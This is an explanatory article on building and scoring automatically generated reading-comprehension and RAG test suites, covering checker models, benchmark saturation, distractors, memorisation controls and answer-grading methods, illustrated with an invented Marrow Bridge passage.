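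Using several generators is an effective way to reduce bias. When Yuan and colleagues combined benchmarks from different models, had the models reword one another's questions, and let each model reconsider its answers after seeing the others', the average bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between the benchmarks' rankings of models and those of human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the reduction in bias came from combining the benchmarks. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

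### Choosing a better checker

A stronger checker answers more of the good questions correctly, so it discards fewer of them. The evidence for choosing a checker from a different developer is weaker. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a tester would learn more by trying a few checkers on a labelled sample than by choosing one based on its developer.

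A checker could also decide whether the passage answers the question at all, without having to find the answer. In *DRS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o mini made this judgement correctly for about 91% of 1,000 labelled questions. This check could help catch questions such as "Who designed the ferry landing?", but it isn't accurate enough to replace the consistency check.

With several checkers, the result depends on how the tester combines their answers. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, six copies of a model, trained with different random starting points, answered each generated question. Requiring all six to give the expected answer kept only about 44% of the questions. A looser method kept about 93% by replacing the expected answer when the copies agreed on another one. Models trained on this larger set had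 an F1 score of 44.6 instead of 40.3 on the most difficult human-written questions, so the strict filter had probably discarded useful material. The replacement step is unsuitable for testing, however, because the new expected answer would come from the models, and a system that correctly gave a different answer would fail.

A majority vote can also fail because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

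Since CQ²A has an expected answer for each question, it could keep a question when any one of several checkers gives that answer. This would save many good questions that a majority vote would reject. It would also give each faulty question more chances to pass, but a matching answer is fairly strong evidence that a question is sound. The researchers who tried the six copies examined 50 human-written questions that their models had answered correctly, and all 50 were valid.

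Another option is to make the checker's job easier than the system's. CQ²A could show the checker which sentence the answer came from, while the system under test would still have to find it. This should prevent the removal of good questions about long passages, where the checker may have overlooked the right sentence. The checker would still need the rest of the passage, because "Ada Lindqvist designed it" doesn't identify the bridge. But the hint could make ambiguous questions look sound. If CQ²A pointed to the sentence about 1931, the checker would probably answer "What happened to the Marrow Bridge?" with the opening, without considering the lorries.

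When every model used to check a good question gets it wrong, only people can save it from being discarded. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, ran 2,200 generated questions through four models. It sent human reviewers the 1,013 questions that at most two models answered correctly, including 147 that all four missed, so wrong answers alone did not disqualify a question.

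Reading every question that CQ²A rejects would take a long time, since its filters discard most of the relation questions. A random sample of 100 rejected questions would be enough for a rough estimate of how many good questions the filters discard. Reviewers could then start with the questions on which all five replies agreed with one another but not with the expected answer. Some of these will have a wrong expected answer. The others will be questions that GPT-4o mini consistently misreads and that a strong system may misread too.

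## Making tests hard enough for large language models

The best language models rarely get questions about a single fact in a short passage wrong. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, estimates that systems had saturated SQuAD within about two years of its release. By mid-2026, developers were judging their flagship models mainly on long tasks, such as repairing software, and much less on fixed sets of questions. Questions like "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?" might confirm that such a model can read, but they would not show which of two such models reads better.

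Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that any model has reached. Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

saturation = exp(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance. A saturation index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the difference. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

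That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which they made so that size alone would not make large benchmarks look unsaturated. If the best and fifth-best models scored 97% and 95% on 10,000 questions, their index would be about 0.59. With the ordinary standard error, which uses all 10,000 questions, the index would be practically zero, because the gap would be about seven standard errors. The choice has much less effect on how benchmarks rank by saturation.

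Adding more questions doesn't help if most of the remaining failures come from faulty tests, even though larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated and new questions are easy to generate. *KAIO* (2025), which presents a set of difficult Korean questions, warns that above a score of about 80%, the remaining errors often come from ambiguous questions or inconsistent labels. In CQ²A's suite, 3% of the questions are still faulty, so if a system answered 99% of the good questions correctly, about three quarters of its reported failures could be false alarms.

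The alternative is to make each question harder. Liang, Arun and colleagues (2024), in *THaMES*, had GPT-4o mini write simple questions about a collection of documents and then rewrite them as harder types, including ones that need several stretches of text and ones with distracting details. Each way of making questions harder can also introduce a new kind of error into the test.

### Questions that need two facts

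A tester can combine two relation triples that share an entity. The Marrow Bridge passage yields [Ada Lindqvist, designed, the Marrow Bridge] and [the city, closed, the Marrow Bridge]. The tester keeps "Ada Lindqvist" as the expected answer and replaces the bridge's name with a description based on the other triple: "Who designed the bridge that the city closed to lorries in 1964?" In principle, the system must identify the bridge before it can find the designer.

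In practice, the question is barely harder, because the passage mentions only one designer. A system could ignore everything after "designed" and still be right. To detect such shortcuts, the tester can delete one of the two sentences and ask the question again. Without the sentence about lorries, most systems would probably still answer "Ada Lindqvist", so the question doesn't need both facts. A better question is "How many years after the Marrow Bridge opened did the city close it to lorries?" The answer, 33, depends on both 1931 and 1964, so deleting either sentence makes the question unanswerable.

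Deleting sentences is a more reliable way to find which ones a question needs than asking a language model. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) reports that models chose fewer sentences than human experts did, and often just one. Gemma 2 27B identified 78.3% of the sentences the experts chose, so it would sometimes label a two-fact question as needing only one fact.

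Adding a step to a question makes it only slightly harder for a system that reads well. A system that gets each fact right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would fail about 4% of two-fact questions and 10% of five-fact questions. A missing fact lowers accuracy much more. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether the retrieved text contained the fact needed for each step of a question. Answer accuracy was 68.7% when the classifier found no facts missing and 8.5% when it found four missing. Part of that drop may be due to the number of steps, since only a question with at least four steps can lack four facts.

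Combining triples also makes errors more likely. If 2.4% of triples are faulty, as in one of the manual checks of extracted triples, about 4.7% of pairs contain at least one faulty triple. A longer question may also have a second right answer that nobody noticed. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) describes a question from HotpotQA whose two source documents supported "actor" as well as the official answer.

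### Questions the passage does not answer

The simplest way to make a question unanswerable is to delete the sentence that answers it. If the tester removes the last sentence of the Marrow Bridge passage, a system asked "In what year did the city close the bridge to lorries?" should say that the passage doesn't give the year. The tester can also take a question from another document, or ask about a detail the passage omits, such as the length of the bridge.

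These tests can reveal a weakness that ordinary questions do not. In the HotpotQA experiments, the model often guessed when the documents lacked the necessary information, despite instructions to infer the answer strictly from the sources.

When a tester deletes a sentence to make a question unanswerable, the main risk is that the rest of the passage still answers it. Suppose the tester deletes "The Marrow Bridge opened in 1931" from a passage that also mentions the bridge's tenth anniversary in 1941. A system that correctly worked out 1931 from the anniversary would fail the test. Searching the passage for "1931" would not reveal this problem. The search can also flag a passage that no longer answers the question, because the year may appear there in connection with some other event.

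In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, a classifier became 8.9 percentage points more accurate when its training labels came from a language model's judgement instead of a search for the answer's words. Letting the classifier read the retrieved passages added another 15.8 points and brought its accuracy to 79.4%. It was still wrong about one time in five, so a person should check at least a sample of the unanswerable questions.

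A suite also needs answerable questions, since a system that always declined to answer would pass every unanswerable one. If half the questions were answerable, that system would score 50%, the same as one that never declined and got every answerable question right. Testers should therefore report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang popularised this kind of test in 2017 by adding sentences to SQuAD paragraphs that resembled the question but did not answer it. For "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?", a tester might add "Tomas Reyer designed the Corran Bridge." The answer is still Ada Lindqvist, but a system that looks for a name near "designed" and "Bridge" may choose Reyer. QAQA also inserts sentences, but takes them from existing data rather than writing them to suggest a particular wrong answer.

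Random clutter does little to mislead a strong model. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, note that the disturbances in an earlier benchmark, NoisyBench, lowered scores on a set of difficult search questions by only about 1%. Their own benchmark, TREKBench-Ctrl, uses documents that support a plausible wrong answer. The table adapts their main types of distractor to the question "May lorries cross the Marrow Bridge?", to which the expected answer is no:

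| Type | Added text | Why it should not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | A guide from 1950: "Lorries may cross the Marrow Bridge." | The city closed the bridge to lorries in 1964 |
| Off the point | A guide from 1970: "Lorries may cross the Corran Bridge." | It is about another bridge |
| Untrustworthy | An anonymous post from 2020: "Lorries may cross the Marrow Bridge again." | The source is unreliable |

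Using only one type of distractor can create a shortcut. Hu and colleagues found that almost all the distractors in two earlier benchmarks were older than the document with the right answer, so a system could do well by always trusting the newest document. To block this strategy, they looked for off-topic pages that were newer than the one with the right answer.

A distractor like the anonymous post can spoil a test, because the city might have reopened the bridge to lorries, and a cautious reader could reasonably answer that the sources disagree. The tester has to state in the instructions which sources count, or choose a distractor about something else. Even then, a sentence such as "Tomas Reyer drew the plans for the bridge" would give the original question a second possible answer, because the reader might take "the bridge" to mean the Marrow Bridge.

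Length is another kind of distraction. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model of July 2026, beat the company's earlier flagship, GPT-5.5, on most of the professional and agentic benchmarks that Kaliaperumal compared. But on MRCR, a test of recall from long texts, it scored 41.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.5%. Placing the Marrow Bridge passage in the middle of a long report might therefore reveal a difference between two models that do equally well on the passage alone. The tester would need to check that the rest of the report doesn't contain other answers to the question.

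### Answers from memory

A hard question is a poor test of reading if the system learned the answer during training. The standard control is to ask each question without its passage. If the system still gives the expected answer, its success with the passage may not be due to reading.

Hu and colleagues ran such a control on questions from three datasets about changing facts, with web search taking the place of a passage. These are the percentages that three models answered correctly:

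| Model | Without search | With search | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 22.9 |

GPT-5.4 had the best score with search, but it also started with the biggest advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from the documents. Ranking the models by how well they used evidence would therefore give a different order than ranking them by correct answers alone.

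Withholding the passage is not a suitable control for every question. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) separates questions about general knowledge, for which a passage is helpful, from questions about the passage itself, such as what its narrator meant. Without the passage, a system can only guess at the second kind, so the control doesn't test its memory. The control is also less informative for yes/no questions, because systems often guess the answer correctly by chance.

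For an obscure or invented passage, the control can also detect questions that give away their own answers. Without the passage, no system should be able to say what the flood did to the ferry landing. If several systems still answer "What did the flood that destroyed the ferry landing do to it?" correctly, the word "destroyed" has given away the answer.

When the control shows that a system answers too many questions from memory, the tester can drop those questions or change the facts in the passage. Suppose the Marrow Bridge were real and famous. The tester could replace "Ada Lindqvist" with "Ingrid Falk" throughout the passage and make "Ingrid Falk" the expected answer. A system that still answered "Ada Lindqvist" would be relying on memory.

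Dates are harder to replace because they depend on one another. Changing the year of the flood from 1928 to 1934 would mean that Lindqvist designed the bridge after 1934, although it opened in 1931. Changing the year of the closure from 1964 to 1957 would cause no such problem in this short passage. In a longer passage, the tester would also have to look for phrases such as "33 years after it opened".

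Changing the designer's name in a passage about a famous bridge also creates a context-memory conflict, because the passage then contradicts the answer the system has memorized. Replacing the bridge's name as well avoids this, since the system then has no memorized answer for the passage to contradict.

### Selecting questions by difficulty

Instead of making every question harder, a tester can generate many questions and keep those that a strong model answers correctly and a weak one doesn't. Here is how this might work on the Marrow Bridge passage:

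| Question | Expected answer | Strong model | Weak model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the Marrow Bridge? | Ada Lindqvist | Ada Lindqvist | Ada Lindqvist | Dropped as too easy |
| How many years after the Marrow Bridge opened did the city close it to lorries? | 33 | 33 | 36 | Kept |
| Who designed the ferry landing? | Ada Lindqvist | The passage does not say | Ada Lindqvist | Dropped, and faulty |
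| Which year was important in the history of the Marrow Bridge? | 1964 | 1964 | 1931 | Kept, but faulty |

The weak model's answer of 36 is the number of years between the flood and the closure, so it is a reading mistake. But this method also keeps the ambiguous question, because the two models happened to choose different right answers. Like the consistency check, it discards any good question that the strong model gets wrong.

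Some easy questions can also enter the suite by chance. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions are too hard for the weak model and that it answers 5% of the other 900 wrong by chance. The tester would keep 145 questions, 45 of them easy. Requiring the weak model to fail each question three times would remove nearly all of the easy ones, as long as its chance errors were independent. The tester should also leave the weak model out of the comparison, because the suite contains only questions it failed.

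Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASK-E*, made this kind of selection a task for the model that writes the questions. Their experiments use mathematics problems, not passages. Each session has four steps:

1. The program picks two solvers from a set of 20 language models.
2. The question writer tries four questions on both solvers and sees summaries of their solutions.
3. The writer composes a final question that it expects only one solver to answer correctly.
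4. Both solvers answer the question. A third model, the cross-checker, answers it three times, and the session counts only if those three answers agree.

The writer succeeds if exactly one solver's answer matches the cross-checker's. In one session, the solvers were a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Ministral model had failed a trial question about counting letter strings that don't contain "AB". The writer then asked a similar question with a different string length and alphabet. The Qwen model correctly answered 2,911, while the Ministral model incorrectly answered 2,397.

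Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate of the five writers, but it succeeded in only 44.9% of its 1,900 sessions. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 37.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 37.2%, Qwen3.5-4B in 27.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 25.2%. The less successful writers produced more questions that both solvers could answer. Replacing the cross-checker with a model from another developer changed each writer's success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

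The trial questions seem essential. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell to 16.3%, and both solvers answered correctly 81.7% of the time. Pratt and colleagues used only 50 questions for this comparison, but they tried each one on all 190 pairs of solvers. So telling a model to write hard questions is unlikely to be enough unless the tester also shows it how particular models answered earlier ones.

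Pratt and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to write better questions. It received a reward of 1 when exactly one of the two solvers was right, 0.2 when both were, and −0.2 when neither was, plus a bonus for variety. They penalised questions that neither solver got right because these may simply be unclear. The success rate rose in all three training runs. The model's own average accuracy in mathematics rose by 1 to 3 percentage points on three of four benchmarks and fell by 0.7 points on the other.

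The score doesn't depend on which solver is right. In 8.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful sessions, the solver that was right had done worse overall. Some of these questions may have exposed a real gap in the better solver's abilities, while others may reflect chance. A writer could also exploit the rule by asking a question with a random answer, such as the result of a coin toss. The cross-checker must give three matching answers, which is meant to prevent this. This requirement rejected at most 1% of any writer's sessions.

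For reading comprehension, the answer extracted from the passage could replace the cross-checker. But questions about passages are ambiguous more often than mathematics problems, so the rejection rate would probably be higher.

### When the system has to find the passage

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of documents before it answers a question. The system usually splits the documents into short sections, and an embedding model turns each section into a vector. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the sections whose vectors are closest to the question's vector and gives them to a language model.

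When a system has to find the relevant passage itself, the question must identify its subject without relying on that passage. "Who designed the bridge?" is clear when the Marrow Bridge passage comes with it, but not when the system has to search documents about hundreds of bridges.

If the system answers "Tomas Reyer", the tester can give it the right passage and ask again to find out whether the search or the reading was at fault. Hu and colleagues automated a more detailed version of this procedure, called TREKTrace:

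| Check | Result | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do the retrieved pages contain the necessary information? | No, and the system's search queries did not ask for it | Search query |
| Do the retrieved pages contain the necessary information? | No, although the queries were adequate | Retrieval |
| Can the system answer from the right pages alone? | No | Interpretation |
| Can it still answer when the other retrieved pages are added? | No | Distraction |

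One wrong answer can have several causes, so TREKTrace checks the reading even if the search failed. Its diagnoses agreed closely with human diagnoses (Cohen's kappa of 0.930). In the few disagreements, it reported a retrieval failure even though another page contained the same information.

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, most failures came after retrieval. The models had the necessary evidence, but conflicting pages often misled them. Better search alone would not have prevented those mistakes. But the questions were about rapidly changing facts, on which old and new pages often disagree. Retrieval may well be the bigger problem in a collection of consistent documents.

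Generated tests suit this procedure because the tester already knows each question's seed passage. Rerunning a failed question with that passage takes one more call to the model. The rerun should use the same model and instructions.

Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-TESTER*, generated tests for complete RAG systems. They used 30 PDF files that GPT-5 Nano had written and 30 real ones from the internet, with 50 questions for each file. Their tool combines three kinds of question:

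- Questions about the most difficult sections, which it finds with a readability formula.
- Questions that the document doesn't answer. A language model either makes these up or writes them from another document.
- Questions about sections that no earlier question has used.

The researchers ran the 3,000 questions on 24 combinations of a language model and an embedding model, or 72,000 tests altogether. For comparison, they ran another 3,000 questions that a simpler generator had written without these strategies. The table groups the reported failures by model:

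| Models tested | RAG-TESTER | Simpler generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four OpenAI models | 8,880 | 7,132 | +24.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 | 8,448 | 7,879 | +7.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 4,305 | 5,282 | −18.5% |
| All | 21,633 | 20,293 | +6.6% |

The paper puts the difference for the OpenAI models at 19.68%, but that figure divides by RAG-TESTER's total instead of the simpler generator's.

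The harder questions had the most effect on the OpenAI models, which failed less often than the others. Maiztegui and colleagues attribute the result for Llama 3.2 to the model's weakness, since even ordinary questions often made it fail. That explains why the simpler generator found many failures, but not why RAG-TESTER found fewer. The unanswerable questions may partly explain this, because a model that often answers "I don't know" will pass them.

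The best combination, GPT-4.1 Mini with OpenAI's largest embedding model, failed 16.9% of the tests. All eight language models were small or old by the standards of 2026, so the strongest current models would probably fail less often. Real documents led to 64% more failures than generated ones, possibly because real documents have irregular layouts and specialist vocabulary. A tester who relies on generated documents could therefore overestimate how well a system will work.

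Some of the tests were not clearly fair. One asked for "the key financial figures" of New Mexico's conservation programmes. The system gave the amounts for two particular projects, at least one of which was in the text it had retrieved, but the expected answer gave two other amounts. Another test asked for the three main functions of the human respiratory system, which the document did not discuss. The system gave a sensible answer based on general knowledge, but failed because it should have declined to answer.

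A language model decided which answers were wrong. Four larger models then reviewed a sample of 382 reported failures from both generators, and the researchers judged only the six cases that the models could not settle. Together, they accepted 80.6% of the sample as real failures. RAG-TESTER's overall lead of 6.6% would disappear if the share of its reported failures that were real was about five percentage points lower than the simpler generator's.

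The totals also don't separate retrieval failures from reading failures, because the researchers did not rerun the failed questions with the right section supplied. However, Llama 3.2 failed 1,211 of RAG-TESTER's questions with one embedding model and 1,576 with another. The questions and the language model were the same, so retrieval probably caused most of the difference.

Research systems go further than ordinary RAG by dividing a question into smaller ones, searching the web repeatedly, and combining what they find on many pages. *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 384 wrong answers from three such systems and looked for the earliest uncorrected mistake in each. In 65.6% of cases, the system had misunderstood the question or divided it badly. Another 24.2% went wrong during the search, and 10.2% in the final reasoning. One system, asked to add the years of John Lennon's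 birth and death, added their digits instead.

Their tool, EMBERS, starts with questions that a system has answered correctly three times. It then makes one of two kinds of change that should leave the answer the same:

- It rewrites the user's question, for example by replacing "the Marrow Bridge" with an indirect description, and the system starts again.
- It rewrites a search query partway through the research, and the system continues from there. "Marrow Bridge lorry closure year" might become "When did they stop letting lorries over the Marrow Bridge?"

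A language model makes these changes and searches the web to check any facts it adds. Changing a query midway lets the tester examine the search without changing how the system understood the question. In the same testing time, EMBERS found 3.21 times as many failures as the better of two other methods.

Some of those failures may not be caused by the altered wording. A system that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has about an even chance of getting it right three times in a row. It would still fail one run in five even if the wording stayed the same, and the researchers ran each altered question only once. The other methods started from the same questions and had the same problem, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the number of failures.

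## Deciding whether the system's answer is wrong

Suppose a tester expects the answer "Ada Lindqvist", and three systems reply "Lindqvist", "It was Ada Lindqvist" and "the city". Any reader of the Marrow Bridge passage can tell that only the last reply is wrong. A program that sorts thousands of replies needs a rule to tell them apart, and a poor rule will mark correct replies as wrong, accept wrong ones, or both.

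### Comparing words

The strictest rule is exact match, which accepts only the expected answer. Programs usually clean up both answers before comparing them. *MUDDLE* (2026) describes the standard steps for SQuAD: converting everything to lower case, removing articles and punctuation, and collapsing extra spaces. "Ferry landing." then matches "the ferry landing", but "Lindqvist" still doesn't match "Ada Lindqvist".

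Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the same F1 score that researchers use for extracted triples, applied to the words of an answer. Precision *P* is the share of the system's words that appear in the expected answer, and recall *R* is the share of the expected words that appear in the system's answer. For "Lindqvist", *P* is 1 and *R* is 1/2, so

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

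To turn this score into a verdict, the tester picks a cut-off, often 0.5. But no cut-off can sort the middle three rows of this table correctly:

| Expected answer | System's answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry landing | Ferry landing. | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Ada Lindqvist | Lindqvist | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Ada Lindqvist | The designer was Ada Lindqvist | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |
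| opened in 1931 | opened in 1964 | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| Ada Lindqvist | the city | 0 | 0.00 | No |

F1 also falls when a system gives wordier answers. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example in which "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. The longer answer would score 0.50 if "The" were removed before scoring. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations, GPT-4o mini's average F1 rose from 18.7% to 52.9% when the researchers changed only its answering prompt. A tester who compares two versions of a product by F1 may therefore be measuring a difference in style.

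### Comparing meanings

QAQA compares answers by embedding similarity, which is meant to recognise right answers that use different words. Shao and colleagues write that QAQA gets its vectors from a model called Phrase-BERT, so that "UK" can match "United Kingdom".

CQ²A gets its vectors from SimCSE. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) trained two versions of this model in *SimCSE*. For the first, they ran each sentence through the model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and trained it to make the two vectors match. For the second, they used labelled pairs of sentences and trained the model to bring the vectors together when one sentence implied the other and push them apart when the sentences contradicted each other.

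Vectors of this kind represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the right answer's vector was closer to the question's only 54% of the time. For SimCSE with four-digit numbers, it was closer 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance.

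The spelling of a number seems to matter more than its value. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on physical measurements. The two examined most closely both rated "2.5 meters" as more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Neither study tested years, but "1931" and "1964" are spelled alike, and "opened in 1931" and "opened in 1964" are even closer in spelling.

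Negation causes a similar problem. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "not" to a long sentence about grants reversed its meaning, but the original and edited sentences still had a similarity of 0.98.

A threshold that suits one embedding model may not suit another. *Semantic similarity prediction is better than other semantic similarity measures* (2023) reports that the popular model S-BERT generally produces higher scores than the alternatives. Liu and colleagues justify CQ²A's 0.75 threshold for filtering questions by citing earlier work, but QAQA's similar threshold of 0.76 was for Phrase-BERT, so the threshold needs to be checked separately for SimCSE.

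### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can compare the system's answer with the expected one, using the question and the passage. Suppose the expected answer is "the Marrow Bridge" and the system replies "the structure that opened in 1931". The two phrases share no important words, and only the passage shows that they refer to the same thing.

CQ²A's judge is ChatGPT, in the form of GPT-4o mini. It receives the passage, the question and both answers, and gives a score from 0 (inconsistent) to 100 (fully consistent) with an explanation. Liu and colleagues list three criteria in the prompt:

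- The answers are very similar in meaning.
- They refer to the same information.
- The system's answer contains the expected answer, and all of the system's answer appears in the passage.

The third criterion allows for systems that copy too much text, but it could also make the judge too lenient, because a system that copied the whole passage would meet it whenever the expected answer was taken from the text. The prompt doesn't specify whether an answer has to meet all three criteria. Liu and colleagues also don't state what score counts as consistent, so another tester would have to choose a cut-off.

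### CQ²A's two-stage oracle

CQ²A combines the two methods. It first computes the SimCSE similarity and accepts the answer if this reaches the threshold. Only pairs below the threshold go to ChatGPT, and CQ²A reports a failure only if ChatGPT also finds the answers inconsistent. The table shows how this could work with a threshold of 0.75 and assumed similarities:

| Expected answer | System's answer | Assumed similarity | ChatGPT's verdict | Result |
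|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Marrow Bridge | the structure that opened in 1931 | 0.45 | Consistent | Rightly accepted |
| Ada Lindqvist | the city | 0.20 | Inconsistent | Rightly reported |
| opened in 1931 | opened in 1964 | 0.90 | Not consulted | Failure missed |

The second stage rechecks only the answers that the first stage flags as wrong, so it cannot catch a wrong answer that the first stage has accepted. ChatGPT could easily tell 1931 from 1964, for example, but it never receives the pair because the first stage accepts the two as a match. The oracle is therefore weakest on wrong answers that closely resemble right ones, which are also the mistakes that a fairly good system is likely to make.

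Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the shares of right answers that the two stages would reject, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the shares of wrong answers that they would accept. If their errors are independent, requiring both to reject an answer gives

false-alarm rate = *f*₁*f*₂

missed-failure rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂

Assume that a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The similarity check rejects 20% of the right answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones, while the judge rejects 5% of the right answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. These invented rates give the following results:

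| Rule for reporting a failure | False alarms | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| The similarity check rejects the answer | 180 | 10 |
| The judge rejects the answer | 45 | 10 |
| Both reject it | 9 | 19 |
| Either rejects it | 216 | 1 |

Compared with using the judge alone, requiring two votes removes 36 false alarms but misses nine more failures. That may be a good choice if a person has to read every report, but a bad one if the system gives out drug doses. The two checks may also make mistakes on the same answers, such as very long ones. The two-vote rule's results would then be closer to those of the judge alone, with more than nine false alarms and fewer than 19 missed failures.

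Exact match would be a safer first stage than similarity because it would not accept "opened in 1964" for resembling "opened in 1931". It would also still save some calls to the judge. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent an answer to a judge only if it failed exact match, and got nearly the same scores as when they sent every answer.

### How well the methods agree with people

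Ho and colleagues had eight language models answer questions from four reading-comprehension datasets: Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Two of the researchers labelled the models' answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect. They dropped 39 of the questions because the dataset's own answer was wrong, which left 1,288 answers. The table shows how closely each method followed the human verdicts:

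| Method | Average correlation with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

Changing the F1 cut-off did not close the gap. The best of the six that they tried, 0.3, raised the correlation only to 0.45.

However, the models were told to reason step by step, and exact match works poorly on wordy replies like theirs. On HotpotQA, only 7.1% of one model's answers matched exactly, while the Qwen judge accepted 84.6%. UnifiedQA-v2 usually replies with a short phrase, so exact match should work better on its answers.

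Correlation can also hide a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the example of a judge that scores answers about 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with them could be 0.95 even though its agreement was only moderate. They therefore prefer Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Han and colleagues compared 54 language models with three human experts on 1,994 answers, 346 of them to SQuAD2 questions. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. The best model's kappa with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.813, while GPT-4o mini, which CQ²A uses, scored 0.709. These figures cover all six of the study's datasets, and the prompts differed from CQ²A's, but they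 suggest that a tester could easily find a better judge than GPT-4o mini.

A model judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still raise many false alarms. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, the judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Since it rejected 37.9% altogether, 28% of its rejections were false alarms. For a stronger system that got 95% of the answers right, about three quarters of the reported failures would be false if the judge made mistakes at the same rates.

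*SciEGQA* (2025) found similar agreement. It used a majority vote of several judges on questions about scientific documents, and people agreed with the vote on 92.0% of 200 answers (κ = 0.802).

Another option is a smaller model trained to compare answers. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) describes one that processes the system's answer and the reference answer together instead of giving each its own vector. On three datasets, its scores followed human judgement more closely than four measures based on words and three based on meaning.

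### Mistakes that judges make

Model judges tend to accept answers with extra content. Ho and colleagues asked what profession two people shared, and the expected answer was "actor". One model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The human annotator marked this wrong, but the Qwen judge accepted it. The judge's correlation with human judgments was only 0.35 for questions about jobs, compared with 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names. A model judge might also accept an answer that named both Ada Lindqvist and the city as designers of the Marrow Bridge.

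Favouritism towards related models seems to be less of a problem here than in ratings of style, because comparing an answer with the expected one leaves little room for preference. Ho and colleagues counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other judges rejected it. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 5.8% of cases, and the other three models they examined did so in less than 1%. They found even less favouritism towards other models in the same family. But this count would miss a bias that several judges shared, so a tester comparing products from rival developers should still try a second judge.

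A more serious problem is that judges can fail to follow an expected answer that contradicts what they have learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct expected answers with false ones and told judges to grade by the answer provided. With random replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the new expected answer, which would produce false alarms in a test.

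This matters to testers who change facts in a passage to stop a system from answering from memory. If they replace a famous designer's name with "Ingrid Falk", the judge may reject that answer even though the passage supports it. The judges in this study did not have a passage, and one might have helped them. Less famous replacement names also caused fewer errors, which is another reason to test on obscure subjects.

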